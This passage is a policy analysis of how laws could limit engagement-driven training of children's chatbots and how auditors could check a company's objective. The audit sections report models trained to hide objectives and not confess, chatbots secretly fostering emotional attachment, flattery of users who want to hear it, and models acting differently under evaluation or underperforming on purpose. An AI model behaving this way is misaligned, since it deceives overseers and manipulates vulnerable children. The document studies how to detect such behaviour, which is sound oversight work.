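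A limit on the objective should also apply to publicly funded chatbots, even though they would have no subscriptions or advertisements to sell. A public agency has to justify its budget, and the easiest figure to show a legislature is how many children use the product each day. An agency that chose between versions by that figure would be optimizing for engagement. A publicly funded chatbot could still address ITIF's concern that restricting targeted advertising would leave poorer families with fewer free services.

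## How a rule on the objective could be written

The table gives five ways a legislature could word a rule limiting what companies optimize for, with an invented sample clause for each. In these clauses, an operator is a company that offers an AI product to children.

| Form | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Ban named measures | An operator may not train a product, or choose between versions of it, to increase children's minutes of use, messages or return visits. |
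| Ban a purpose | An operator may not train or design a product for the purpose of prolonging children's use of it. |
| Require a priority | When it trains a product or chooses between versions, an operator must put children's safety and learning before engagement. |
| Require proof of benefit | An operator may not release a change that increases children's use unless a controlled trial shows that the change also benefits them. |
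| Require disclosure | An operator must publish the measures it uses to train the product, choose between versions and judge its staff. |

### Banning named measures

A ban on using figures such as return visits in training and selection is the easiest form of the rule for a judge to apply, because the judge only has to determine whether the company used them. The ban must still allow operators to collect these figures, since an operator has to count minutes to apply the two-hour limit in Adam's Law.

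The clause should also settle whether an operator may use a banned measure to reject versions of its product. An operator might pick versions by how much children learn but reject any that lowers return visits. That check may rule out some of the versions that teach best, even though the operator never tried to raise return visits. Meta's researchers proposed a similar check for predicted hearts.

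Fairplay's model bill comes close to this form by forbidding companies to train chatbots on the chats of anyone under 18. But it defines training as using what users give the chatbot to "adjust or modify a model". The ban therefore probably wouldn't stop a company from comparing two finished models, because that adjusts neither, or from using records of when a child logs in, because the child didn't give the chatbot that information.

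A company can also obey a ban on named measures by switching to another measure that rises with them. The ban discards some useful information, too. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, researcher Jonathan Stray says there is a good argument that someone who returns to a product for months or years is getting something out of it.

### Banning a purpose

A purpose clause can cover measures and tactics that the rule doesn't list. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) restricts rewards and affirmations that an AI companion gives a minor "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" the minor spends with it. The clause refers to the purpose of rewarding the child, so the law doesn't directly cover training. It also exempts software that operates solely for education, which would probably include a maths tutor.

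As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) would have made it a felony to "knowingly train" AI to do any of eight things, including encouraging suicide, providing emotional support and simulating a human being. An article in the National Law Review objected that this would criminalize core features of virtually every major chatbot. A company that taught its tutor to reassure a child after a wrong answer might have committed a felony. The word "knowingly" might also have exempted a company that trained only for return visits and accidentally produced a clingy companion. Legislators replaced the ban with a request for a study, and the state commission responsible plans to approve its final report in January 2027, according to TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026).

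A company's purpose is also hard to prove, as it is under China's ban on certain design goals, because a company that wants children to use its product longer may also want them to enjoy learning fractions.

### Putting safety or learning first

The model bill from the Future of Life Institute would require operators to "prioritize user safety over engagement and revenue optimization". Public Citizen's *Model State Law* has a narrower clause, which applies only when a user indicates an intention to harm themselves or someone else. The company's systems must then respond in a way that puts users' safety and well-being before the company's other interests.

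The rest of Public Citizen's law consists of rules about how chatbots behave. Companies could not offer minors a chatbot that claims to have feelings, simulates a personal relationship, or nudges them to return "for emotional support or companionship". A tutor that hints that a surprise is coming tomorrow does not clearly do any of these things, and the law would let its maker train it to increase return visits.

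A priority doesn't specify how much of one objective a company may trade for another. The maker of the homework tutor from the first section could claim that helpfulness came first because it had the larger weight, even though training still favoured the teaser. A stricter clause could let companies use engagement only to choose between versions that are equally good for children. But a small or careless test of learning will rate many versions as equal because it can't detect the differences between them, so a company with a worse test could use engagement more often.

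### Requiring proof of benefit

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper et al., 2025), a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes something similar for recommender systems. Platforms would have to keep a group of users on an unchanged version for at least 12 months. They would then compare this holdout group with everyone else on retention, survey answers, and measures of harm or benefit, and publish the results. Changes meant only to prevent immediate harm could go to both groups.

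A holdout group can be used to measure the combined effect of a year of changes. A rule that examined each change separately would need a threshold. If that threshold were a 5 percent increase in use, a company could release ten changes that each added 4 percent, raising use by 48 percent without any proof of benefit. The drawback of a holdout group for chatbots is that models improve within months, so children in the group would spend much of the year with an outdated tutor.

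Trials of single changes also have drawbacks. If children's test gains vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, a company needs about 900 children per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point difference, so a start-up with 500 users couldn't run the trial. A large company could run twenty trials of useless changes and expect about one to pass by chance at the usual 5 percent standard. To prevent this, the rule would have to require companies to name their measure in advance and report every trial, including the failures.

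*Better Feeds* also deals with companies that don't know what benefits children. By default, platforms would have to optimize minors' feeds for long-term value, and a platform without enough information to do that would have to show an unpersonalized feed. Because personalization is valuable to platforms, they would have a reason to find out what benefits children. The equivalent for a chatbot might be to switch off memory and stop training on children's reactions until the company has evidence of benefit.

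### Requiring disclosure

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that a company would keep updating while its system is in use. It would list the measures in the reward and explain why the company chose them. It would also list measures that designers use to tune the system but leave out of the reward, which should include A/B tests. The company would also record known cases of the system scoring well in unwanted ways, and log each change with the reason for it. One question in a worked example about BlenderBot 3, Meta's 2022 chatbot, was whether designers judged it by conversation length.

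*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier policy paper, proposed completing reward reports before a system goes into use. For a children's product, both an initial report and later entries are useful. The initial report records what the company meant to optimize, and the later entries record what it did when revenue fell short.

Moehring and colleagues propose requiring platforms to publish their ranking weights in quartiles instead of exact numbers, because the numbers are hard to interpret and companies may call them trade secrets. But quartiles can mislead, since even a small weight can have a noticeable effect. In Meta's experiment, predicted hearts had the smallest weight in the reward, yet the model received noticeably more hearts.

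A disclosure rule lets a company optimize for anything it is willing to disclose. Moehring and colleagues point out that a company could publish one set of measures and use another for its own decisions, so they want an independent auditor to check. Few parents would read the published list, but journalists, rival companies and school districts might.

### Three versions of a tutor

Suppose a company tests three new versions of a maths tutor against the current one for four weeks, each on its own randomly chosen group of children. The Plain version explains a step and stops. The Warm version also uses the child's name and interests. The Teaser version adds lavish praise and hints about tomorrow's surprise. The company measures learning as the average gain on a 100-point test, counting every child who started. All the numbers in this example are invented.

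| Version | Learning | Minutes per day | Return next day | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 8 points | 20 | 50% | 70% |
| Plain | 12 points | 18 | 47% | 66% |
| Warm | 10 points | 23 | 54% | 75% |
| Teaser | 7 points | 30 | 61% | 82% |

The company earns more when children use the tutor more, and it follows the letter of each rule.

| Rule | Version it releases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
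| No rule | Teaser | It leads on every measure of use |
| Ban on minutes | Teaser | It leads on return visits and thumbs-up |
| Ban on minutes and return visits | Teaser | It leads on thumbs-up |
| Ban on all three measures | Plain | Only learning is left |
| Ban on the purpose of prolonging use | Teaser | The company says children like it best |
| Learning first, strictly | Plain | It teaches most |
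| Learning first, if that means no worse than now | Warm | It is the most used version that passes |
| Learning first, if that means a gain of at least 5 points | Teaser | All the versions pass |
| Proof of benefit | Warm | It raises both use and learning |
| Disclosure | Teaser | The company must publish how it chose |

Banning a company from optimizing for minutes of use changes nothing, even if the ban also covers return visits. The company could still choose a version by its thumbs-up ratings, and its staff could sincerely believe that those ratings show what children want. But the version with the best ratings is the only new one that teaches less than the current tutor.

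Under the purpose ban, the outcome depends on the records. A regulator could win with an email showing that the company chose Teaser to keep children on the app. The three readings of "learning first" lead to three different versions, so a legislature that wrote only the sample clause would leave the choice among them to the company and the courts.

Plain teaches the most in four weeks, but fewer children come back to it, which could matter more over a school year, so it is not clearly the best choice. The proof rule allows Warm because it requires only that more use bring more benefit. It would also allow a version that added 20 minutes of use a day and only half a point of learning, unless the law required the benefit to be in proportion to the added use.

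### Ways around the rule

Thumbs-up ratings are one of many measures that correlate with return visits. A company could also reward its model for subscription renewals, the length of a child's messages, or the reactions of another language model playing a child. A ban on every measure that correlates with return visits might also cover tests of learning, because children probably return more often to a tutor that teaches them well. It seems more workable for a law to ban named measures, along with any prediction or simulation of them, and to let a regulator add to the list.

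All five sample clauses cover selecting or changing a product as well as training it, which would rule out the most obvious use of A/B tests. The law would also have to define a version of the product to include its buttons, greetings and settings. Otherwise a company could keep the model fixed and test everything else in the product.

A company can also steer a chatbot without training it, by writing an instruction such as "End every answer with a question the child will want to come back to" into its standing instructions, or system prompt. A ban on named measures would apply if the company chose that sentence by testing it against fifty others for return visits. It would not apply if a writer simply thought of the sentence, so a behaviour rule would have to cover that case.

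Developers can also optimize a model for longer conversations through their choice of training data. Suppose engineers take the longest tenth of a tutor's past conversations with children and train a new model to imitate the tutor's side of them. The formal objective is accurate prediction, as in pretraining, and no reward depends on conversation length. The model still learns to talk the way the tutor did in the longest conversations. A ban should therefore also cover choosing training examples by a banned measure.

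Pressure can also come from pay. Many technology companies give each team an objective with a few numerical targets and tie bonuses or promotion to them. A manager whose bonus depends on daily users has an incentive to favor Teaser, even if the test report covers only learning. Moehring and colleagues would require platforms to publish the targets of the teams that design recommender systems, and would treat targets based only on engagement as a cause for alarm. A stricter law could forbid such targets for anyone who trains or selects a children's product. Sales staff could keep their targets, since selling the tutor to more schools does not require keeping each child on it longer.

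### When another company trained the model

Suppose a toy company licenses a general chatbot model for a talking bear, and the model's developer trained it partly on adults' thumbs-up ratings. The toy company never saw the reward used in training and can't change it. The developer may not know that its model is being used in a toy.

Published laws and bills answer the question of responsibility differently:

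- Adam's Law, in the text that CalMatters reproduces, puts its duties on whoever makes the companion chatbot available to a user in the state. That is probably the toy company.
- Public Citizen's *Model State Law Protecting Young Children from Chatbot Toys* would ban making, selling or distributing a toy with a companion chatbot. It names nobody further up the chain.
- A bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes anyone who "develops" a companion AI product. The model's developer could reply that it built a general model and that the toy company made it a companion.
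- Fairplay's bill covers anyone who creates or distributes a chatbot. A provider would be liable for injuries its chatbot caused even if it took all reasonable care and had no contract with the user.
- Tennessee's original bill covered a developer that knew its language model would be used to teach another AI.

The Tennessee definition addresses a gap that arises when a company trains a small model on a large model's answers. The small model may pick up behaviors that the large one learned through engagement training, even though the company training the small model never handles any engagement data.

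The developer controls the reward and the toy company knows that the users are children, so neither can comply alone. A workable rule could require developers to tell business customers which measures they used to train and select their models. It could then bar toy companies from putting a model in a children's product if its developer had used a banned measure. This would give developers a commercial reason to offer models trained without engagement data, though toy companies might find few to buy at first.

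Open models, which anyone can download and run, complicate this arrangement. The developer may be abroad and have no contract with the toy company, so a state could realistically act only against the toy company. The state could require the company to use only models with a published training record, or to test the bear for a list of behaviours before sale. Testing is easier to comply with, but a rule that requires it would regulate the bear's behaviour instead of the model's training objective.

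The toy company is responsible for its own choices, whoever trained the models. If it gives families bears that run on three different models and then licenses the model whose bears children play with longest, it has optimized for play time.

### Whether learning or wellbeing can be the objective

A ban on named measures lets a company optimize for an unlisted substitute for engagement. A priority rule or a proof rule needs an agreed measure of benefit, and Goodhart's law applies to that measure as much as to minutes of use.

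Learning is the easier of the two to measure, at least for a maths tutor, because the tests are cheap and schools already give similar ones. A company could still game the tests by drilling children on the questions or by testing them five minutes after the lesson. To prevent this, someone outside the company could write the questions and give the test a month later.

A less obvious problem is that the average gain can rise when children quit. Suppose 100 children start with a tutor. Half of them gain 14 points and half gain 6, for an average of 10. The company then makes the tutor less patient, and 30 of the slower children leave having learned nothing. The 70 who remain average 11.7 points, although no child has learned more than before. If all 100 children are counted, the average falls from 10 to 8.2.

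Counting every child who started also addresses part of the companies' case for tracking return visits. A tutor so dull that children abandon it will score badly on learning, because the children who left learned little. The company therefore has a reason to make the tutor enjoyable even if return visits are not part of the reward.

Even a good test covers only part of what a child needs. A tutor trained on fractions scores might make children anxious or bored with maths, and the score would not show it. A story app or a talking bear has no obvious test. If the law let each company choose its own test, some would probably claim that any product was educational, as television stations did with *The Jetsons*.

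Wellbeing changes slowly, has many causes and is usually measured by asking people. *Better Feeds*, by Moehring and colleagues, defines long-term value as what users want when they think ahead, and would measure it through stated preferences, surveys and signs of regret. This makes sense for adults, but a five-year-old can't say what she will be glad of next year. For minors, the report also suggests relying on evidence from public health authorities. It says engagement alone can't show that users benefit, but lists daily use over time among the ways a platform might measure long-term value. A company could therefore put return visits back into the objective as such a measure.

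Training a chatbot directly on a wellbeing survey would be risky. If it were rewarded when children said they felt better, it could learn to cheer them up just before the question, or to make them feel unkind for saying they were sad. The simulated therapist that Williams and colleagues trained similarly learned to tell susceptible users what they wanted to hear.

Wellbeing is safer to use as a check on releases than as part of the reward. An outside researcher could survey children at times the company doesn't know, and a bad result could block a new version. The company also should not pick the highest-scoring of fifty versions, because that would be another way of optimizing for the survey.

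Several measures are harder to game than one. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that developers should train and evaluate companion models for warmth together with truthfulness, disagreement, privacy, boundaries, autonomy and healthy exit. A chatbot that became warmer by agreeing with everything would score lower on disagreement. Some of these qualities are also much easier to test than wellbeing. To test for healthy exit, a tester can say goodbye to a chatbot a thousand times and count how often it tries to make the user stay.

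A legislature could reasonably require a product sold as a maths tutor to put learning first, as measured by an independent test. For companions and toys, available measures can identify some harmful versions but can't define the best one. An American legislature has another reason for caution, because a required objective would be harder to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on optimizing for minutes of use.

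## How an objective could be audited

A company that agrees to stop training a children's AI tutor to encourage return visits still has to show that it has stopped. An auditor could read the company's records, test the model, or run an experiment on its users, but only the records are direct evidence of what the company rewarded.

### Company records

Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that the maker of the homework tutor from the first section has set b, the weight on return visits, to zero. The auditor could start with the training configuration, the file that lists the rewards and their weights. But it might list a single reward called "quality", which a reward model calculates. The auditor then needs the data used to train that reward model. If the labels record whether the user kept chatting, as Chai's did, the company has trained the tutor for engagement and called it "quality". If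 people supplied the labels, the auditor also needs their instructions, because raters who look for replies that "keep the child interested" can end up rewarding engagement.

An auditor with access to the reward model could check the objective more directly. The auditor could write a thousand pairs of goodbyes, identical except that one of each pair adds a teaser about tomorrow, and see which the reward model scores higher. If it consistently scores the version with the teaser higher, training will push the tutor toward teasers, whatever the company intended. This check doesn't involve testing on children and needs very little computing.

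These files cover only training. To find out how the company chose between versions, the auditor needs the logs of its A/B tests and the documents behind each launch decision. A log may contain forty measures with no record of which one decided the choice. For the GPT-4o update, only OpenAI's own account confirmed that good test results had outweighed testers' doubts.

The audit relies on records the company writes itself, so it can miss whatever they omit. An engineer could leave a training run off the list, or a manager could choose a version of the model in a conversation that nobody wrote down. An auditor can catch some omissions by comparing the listed runs with the company's computing bills, or by asking the company to repeat a small run and checking that the stated reward produces a similar model.

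### Documents from lawsuits

Lawsuits have revealed internal goals that no company had volunteered. At a Los Angeles trial in February 2026 over harm to a young user, the plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set goals to increase the time users spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg testified that the company had since changed its approach. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent.

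The emails are good evidence of what Meta's leaders wanted at the time. They don't show how that goal entered the ranking formula, or whether it was still there ten years later. An auditor would need the configurations to determine that, though a jury could decide whether a company was negligent without them.

*A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) puts Meta's August settlement with the state attorneys general at $18 billion, a little above Lecher's figure. The settlement brought changes to Meta's platforms, but the terms Lecher described, on like counts and notifications, concern features rather than what the feed maximizes. Settling also spares a company from defending its documents in front of a jury.

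Lawsuits may force similar disclosure from chatbot companies. MLex (2026) counted at least 20 wrongful death cases among the American lawsuits against AI companies. But the records become public only if a case gets far enough, usually years after the children used the product.

### The FTC's orders to chatbot companies

A regulator can ask companies for information without waiting for an enforcement case. In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. It used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose.

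The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to answer, and a company official has to swear to the answers. Several of the questions come close to an audit of the objective. The order asks for:

- any link the company has drawn between its revenue and numerical measures of use
- plans to "materially increase the frequency or duration" of chat sessions
- how the company trained and fine-tuned each product, and whether this differed by age group
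- research on what affects session length or overall engagement, including A/B tests
- the main metrics and thresholds for judging whether a version met the company's standards, and the job title of whoever approved its release

The order also calls for monthly figures on minutes of use by age group, at the median, 75th and 95th percentiles. The higher percentiles matter because a small group of children who chat for hours can go unnoticed in an average. If the median for teenagers stayed at 12 minutes a day while the 95th percentile rose from two hours to four, the average might barely move.

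None of the questions separately covers the reward or the instructions given to raters, so a company might describe its training at length without making clear what it rewarded. The FTC can publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so parents will probably not learn what any one company trained for.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the companies could ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the orders, and the FTC can go to court if a company doesn't comply. FTC studies of this kind usually end in a staff report. In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex that the companies were cooperating and that data was arriving. He expected to publish the report "sometime next year", which would be fast, since these studies usually take about five years. He also said he wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement cases.

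The FTC has since opened a separate line of inquiry. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents. Anthropic had not received one of the 2025 orders.

### Inferring a reward from conversations

An auditor without access to records can try to work backwards. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and trains a model to behave in ways that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Southern California applied this method to companion chatbots. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, proceeded as follows:

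1. They gathered about 47,000 turns of conversation. Users had donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, and 145 of these remained after the team removed role play and very short chats. Another 386 transcripts came from 110 people who talked once a week for four weeks with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.
2. A language model sorted each user message into one of five states: distress with an outside cause, internal distress, seeking help, stating an important belief, or none of these. It sorted each reply into one of seven kinds, such as practical help, a follow-up question or agreement with the user's belief.
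3. The team counted how often each kind of reply, in each state, led to each possible next state.
4. Software then searched for the reward that best explained the replies, on the assumption that the chatbot usually, but not always, picks the reply with the highest value.
5. The team turned the reward into a response policy, the probability of each kind of reply in each state, and repeated the whole fit on resampled conversations to see how stable it was.

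In step 4, the probability of reply a in state s is

exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all seven kinds of reply, and Q is the reward for a reply plus the expected value of what follows it.

The three chatbots responded differently to distress. When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to offer practical help, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because the data mixed 112 characters.

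GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. Its probability of asking a follow-up question when users expressed internal distress fell by about 8 percentage points a week. It set more boundaries and referred users elsewhere more often, but rarely challenged what they said. The company presumably did not retrain the model during those weeks, and the chatbot kept memories between sessions, so memory is a more likely cause than a new training reward. An auditor who assumed the inferred reward was the training objective would have concluded that the objective had changed.

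Chu and colleagues state that their method cannot recover a company's training objective. Their estimates reflect the combined effect of the model, its standing instructions and its safety filters. Overall, the method predicted new conversations about as well as simple counts of how often each reply followed each kind of message, though it did better in rare situations. The labels were also imperfect, as the language model found only about three in ten of the replies that people classed as pushback, boundary-setting or referral.

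The main problem is that different rewards can produce the same behaviour, and better labels would not solve it. Suppose a chatbot answers a sad child with a question 73 percent of the time and with advice 27 percent of the time. If we ignore later turns, the formula requires the question to score one point more than the advice, as it does under all three of these invented rewards.

| Possible reward | Score for the question | Score for the advice |
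|---|---|---|
| One point for asking a question | 1 | 0 |
| Five times the chance that the child writes back (0.9 or 0.7) | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| How helpful a child psychologist would rate the reply, out of ten | 8 | 7 |

The same chatbot behavior could come from either of two objectives, only one of which a ban on engagement objectives would forbid. Counting later turns makes the ambiguity worse, because a chatbot might ask questions because asking is itself rewarded or because it leads to a later state that is rewarded.

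An auditor can narrow down which reward a chatbot was trained on by looking for situations in which the possible rewards favour different replies. If a child writes that she has to go to bed, replying with a question raises the chance that she writes back, but a psychologist would prefer a plain good night. A chatbot that keeps asking questions is better explained by a reward for getting replies than by a reward based on psychologists' judgments. But the company may have rewarded questions for good reasons, and the model may have learned to ask them everywhere.

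### Searching for a planted objective

Auditing games test whether investigators can find a model's objective when someone else already knows it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it had learned reward models favour, including odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Further training taught the model to hide this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to find it.

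The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity. But the training data was unusually informative because it included documents that spelled out the habits. A company that trained a tutor on return visits would instead have a column of ones and zeros recording whether each child came back.

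Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, turned the game into a repeatable test by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. They built 56 versions of an open Meta model with 14 hidden behaviours between them, and trained them not to confess. In one behaviour, which resembles what an engagement objective might produce, the model secretly steers conversations to make the user emotionally attached to it. The investigator could chat with each model, use one extra tool, and submit ten guesses.

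With chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools for examining the model's internals did worse than the best tools that only prompted it. This is compatible with the result of Anthropic's game, because the investigator here never had the training data.

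Emotional bonding and flattery were among the easiest behaviours to find, because they appeared in ordinary conversation. Behaviours that appear only with certain users were harder to find. One set of models gave uncritical praise only to people who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with them. A tool that made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply exposed one of these models in 14 of 16 attempts and another in 15 of 16, because the models kept writing as users who worked at Anthropic. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a chatbot has learned to treat children differently.

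The investigator's success depended heavily on how the team had trained each model. It averaged only 22 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then from stricter training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted on purpose may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. Training on millions of children's reactions would probably produce the gradual kind.

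### Simulated children

Regulators can also test a finished product from outside by having software play the child. Singapore's media regulator has tested chatbots this way, with software playing users in suicidal crisis. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a language model played six people, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. These personas held 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the chatbots' public interfaces. Another language model then marked harmful replies, such as those that validated harmful beliefs or took the place of human contact.

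Replika and three Character.AI characters averaged 15.1 harmful marks per conversation, compared with 5.0 for four general chatbots. The general chatbots also differed widely from one another. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, about three fifths of the four chatbots' combined total, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4.

Liao and colleagues describe companion apps as optimized for engagement, but their test measures behaviour and cannot show what any company trained for. Grok is sold as a general assistant and did nearly as badly as the companions, which is a reason for caution about inferring a product's objective from its score. The marking also needs more checking, because six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful and helpful behaviour, but that review does not show whether the language model applied them correctly.

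A test aimed at the objective would use more ordinary scenes. Simulated children of different ages could say goodbye, mention homework or say they are seeing friends, and the auditor could count how often the chatbot tries to keep them talking. The auditor could also run the same scripts on every new release. If these attempts became more frequent over five releases in a row, the auditor would have good reason to ask for the A/B tests behind those releases.

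Random conversations would rarely include susceptible users like the minority that Williams and colleagues simulated. Writing personas for likely vulnerabilities is more efficient, but it misses any that nobody thought of. A simulated child also can't show whether a real one would come back the next night or sleep less.

### Experiments on real users

Measuring a product's effects on children requires comparing children who use different versions. Companies already do this in A/B tests, which usually last days or weeks. Year-long holdout groups, like those Moehring and colleagues propose for feeds, can show effects that build up more slowly.

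Suppose a companion app keeps 5 percent of its teenage users on last January's version. By December, the other users open the app 20 percent more often than this holdout group, and 12 percent of them report trouble stopping, compared with 10 percent of the holdout group. A regulator would have evidence that a year of changes raised use and made stopping harder. The company would need survey answers from about 3,800 teenagers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that two-point difference in trouble stopping. Companies with the largest apps could survey that many, but most makers of talking toys could not.

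Such a result still wouldn't show what the objective was, because the company might have chosen each release because it increased return visits, or might have improved the app's stories without foreseeing the effect. But a regulator could use the result to decide where to look, and could ask what the company measured when it approved each change.

The comparison can only detect changes made after the starting version. If the app was already as clingy as possible in January, the two groups will look alike in December, and the company will appear to have done nothing wrong. A better comparison group would use a version trained and selected without engagement data. That version would be expensive for the company to build, but the experiment would then test something close to the rule itself.

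Experiments on minors also need an ethical justification. American rules for federally funded research generally allow studies that pose no more than minimal risk to children if a parent gives permission and the child, if old enough, agrees. Companies' own product tests usually fall outside those rules, so a company can test a more insistent goodbye message on 12-year-olds without anyone's approval, while a university would need approval to study its effect.

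Removing a suspected harm is easier to justify than adding one. Researchers could reasonably give half of a group of consenting families a version without teasers, since every child would otherwise have had them. Designing a more manipulative version to measure the damage would be much harder to defend. The experiment should also have a rule for stopping early if one group does clearly worse. Parents who consent may be the ones who already watch their children's use closely, so the results may not apply to less closely supervised children.

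### Audits and data access in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act combines several of these kinds of access. Online platforms and search engines designated by the Commission must pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission generally designates those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company has met its duties, including assessing and reducing risks to minors. The company publishes the report but may remove confidential information.

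The company chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has some reason to avoid offending it. The audit covers whether the company handled its risks properly, not what its system maximizes. An auditor could therefore approve a careful risk assessment of a feed that the company still optimizes for time spent.

The Commission can require a designated company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Since October 2025, researchers independent of commercial interests have also been able to apply, through a national regulator, for non-public data to study risks such as harm to minors. The Commission's rules list A/B test results among the data they may request. A research team could therefore ask a video platform for every test that changed teenagers' viewing time and see which versions the platform kept.

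A platform can ask the regulator to change a data request if complying would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, and companies are likely to argue that a reward or ranking formula is a trade secret. The larger gap is that these duties apply to a chatbot only if it counts as an online platform or search engine and is big enough, which leaves out most companion apps, tutors and toys. A similar access rule for children's products could apply to any company with more than a modest number of young users.

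### What an auditor could certify

The table assumes that a law bans named measures, such as return visits, and that an auditor has a legal right to see the company's files.

| Statement | Evidence | Could an auditor certify it today? |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded training runs did not reward a banned measure | Configurations, reward-model data, rater instructions | Yes |
| The company did not choose a version by a banned measure | A/B test logs, launch documents, interviews with staff | Only as far as the records and staff are reliable |
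| This version rarely presses children to stay | Repeated tests with simulated children | Yes, for the situations tested |
| The chatbot treats no group of children worse than the rest | Large samples of children's real conversations | No, because auditors rarely have access to them |
| Training has left no hidden tendency to seek attachment | Tests on the model's behaviour and internal connections | No, because the methods miss too much |
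| The product does not make children lonelier | Long experiments with a suitable comparison group | No, because few companies run them |

The auditors that Adam's Law will require from 2029 could gather much of the evidence for the first two rows, though the law doesn't ask them to report on either. For a toy that runs on another company's model, the auditor would also need that developer's records. Without them, the auditor could certify at most that the toy company itself added no banned measure.

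Tests on a model are also less reliable if the model can recognize them. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work on models that act differently when they detect an evaluation. They also cite a study in which investigators who could only exchange messages with models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. This can happen without a company planning it, because a model that has learned to respond differently to different people may also respond differently to a simulated child whose spelling is too good or who says goodbye a hundred times in a row.

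Auditors can make tests harder for a model to recognize by starting from real conversations, with names removed, and letting the model continue them. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. If a chatbot lets 98 percent of simulated children leave without protest but only 80 percent of real ones, the test result is a poor guide to how it treats real children. Stored conversations avoid this problem because nobody was testing the chatbot when it produced those replies. But they contain what children have told a machine in confidence, so a law that gave auditors access would have to limit who could read them and for how long.
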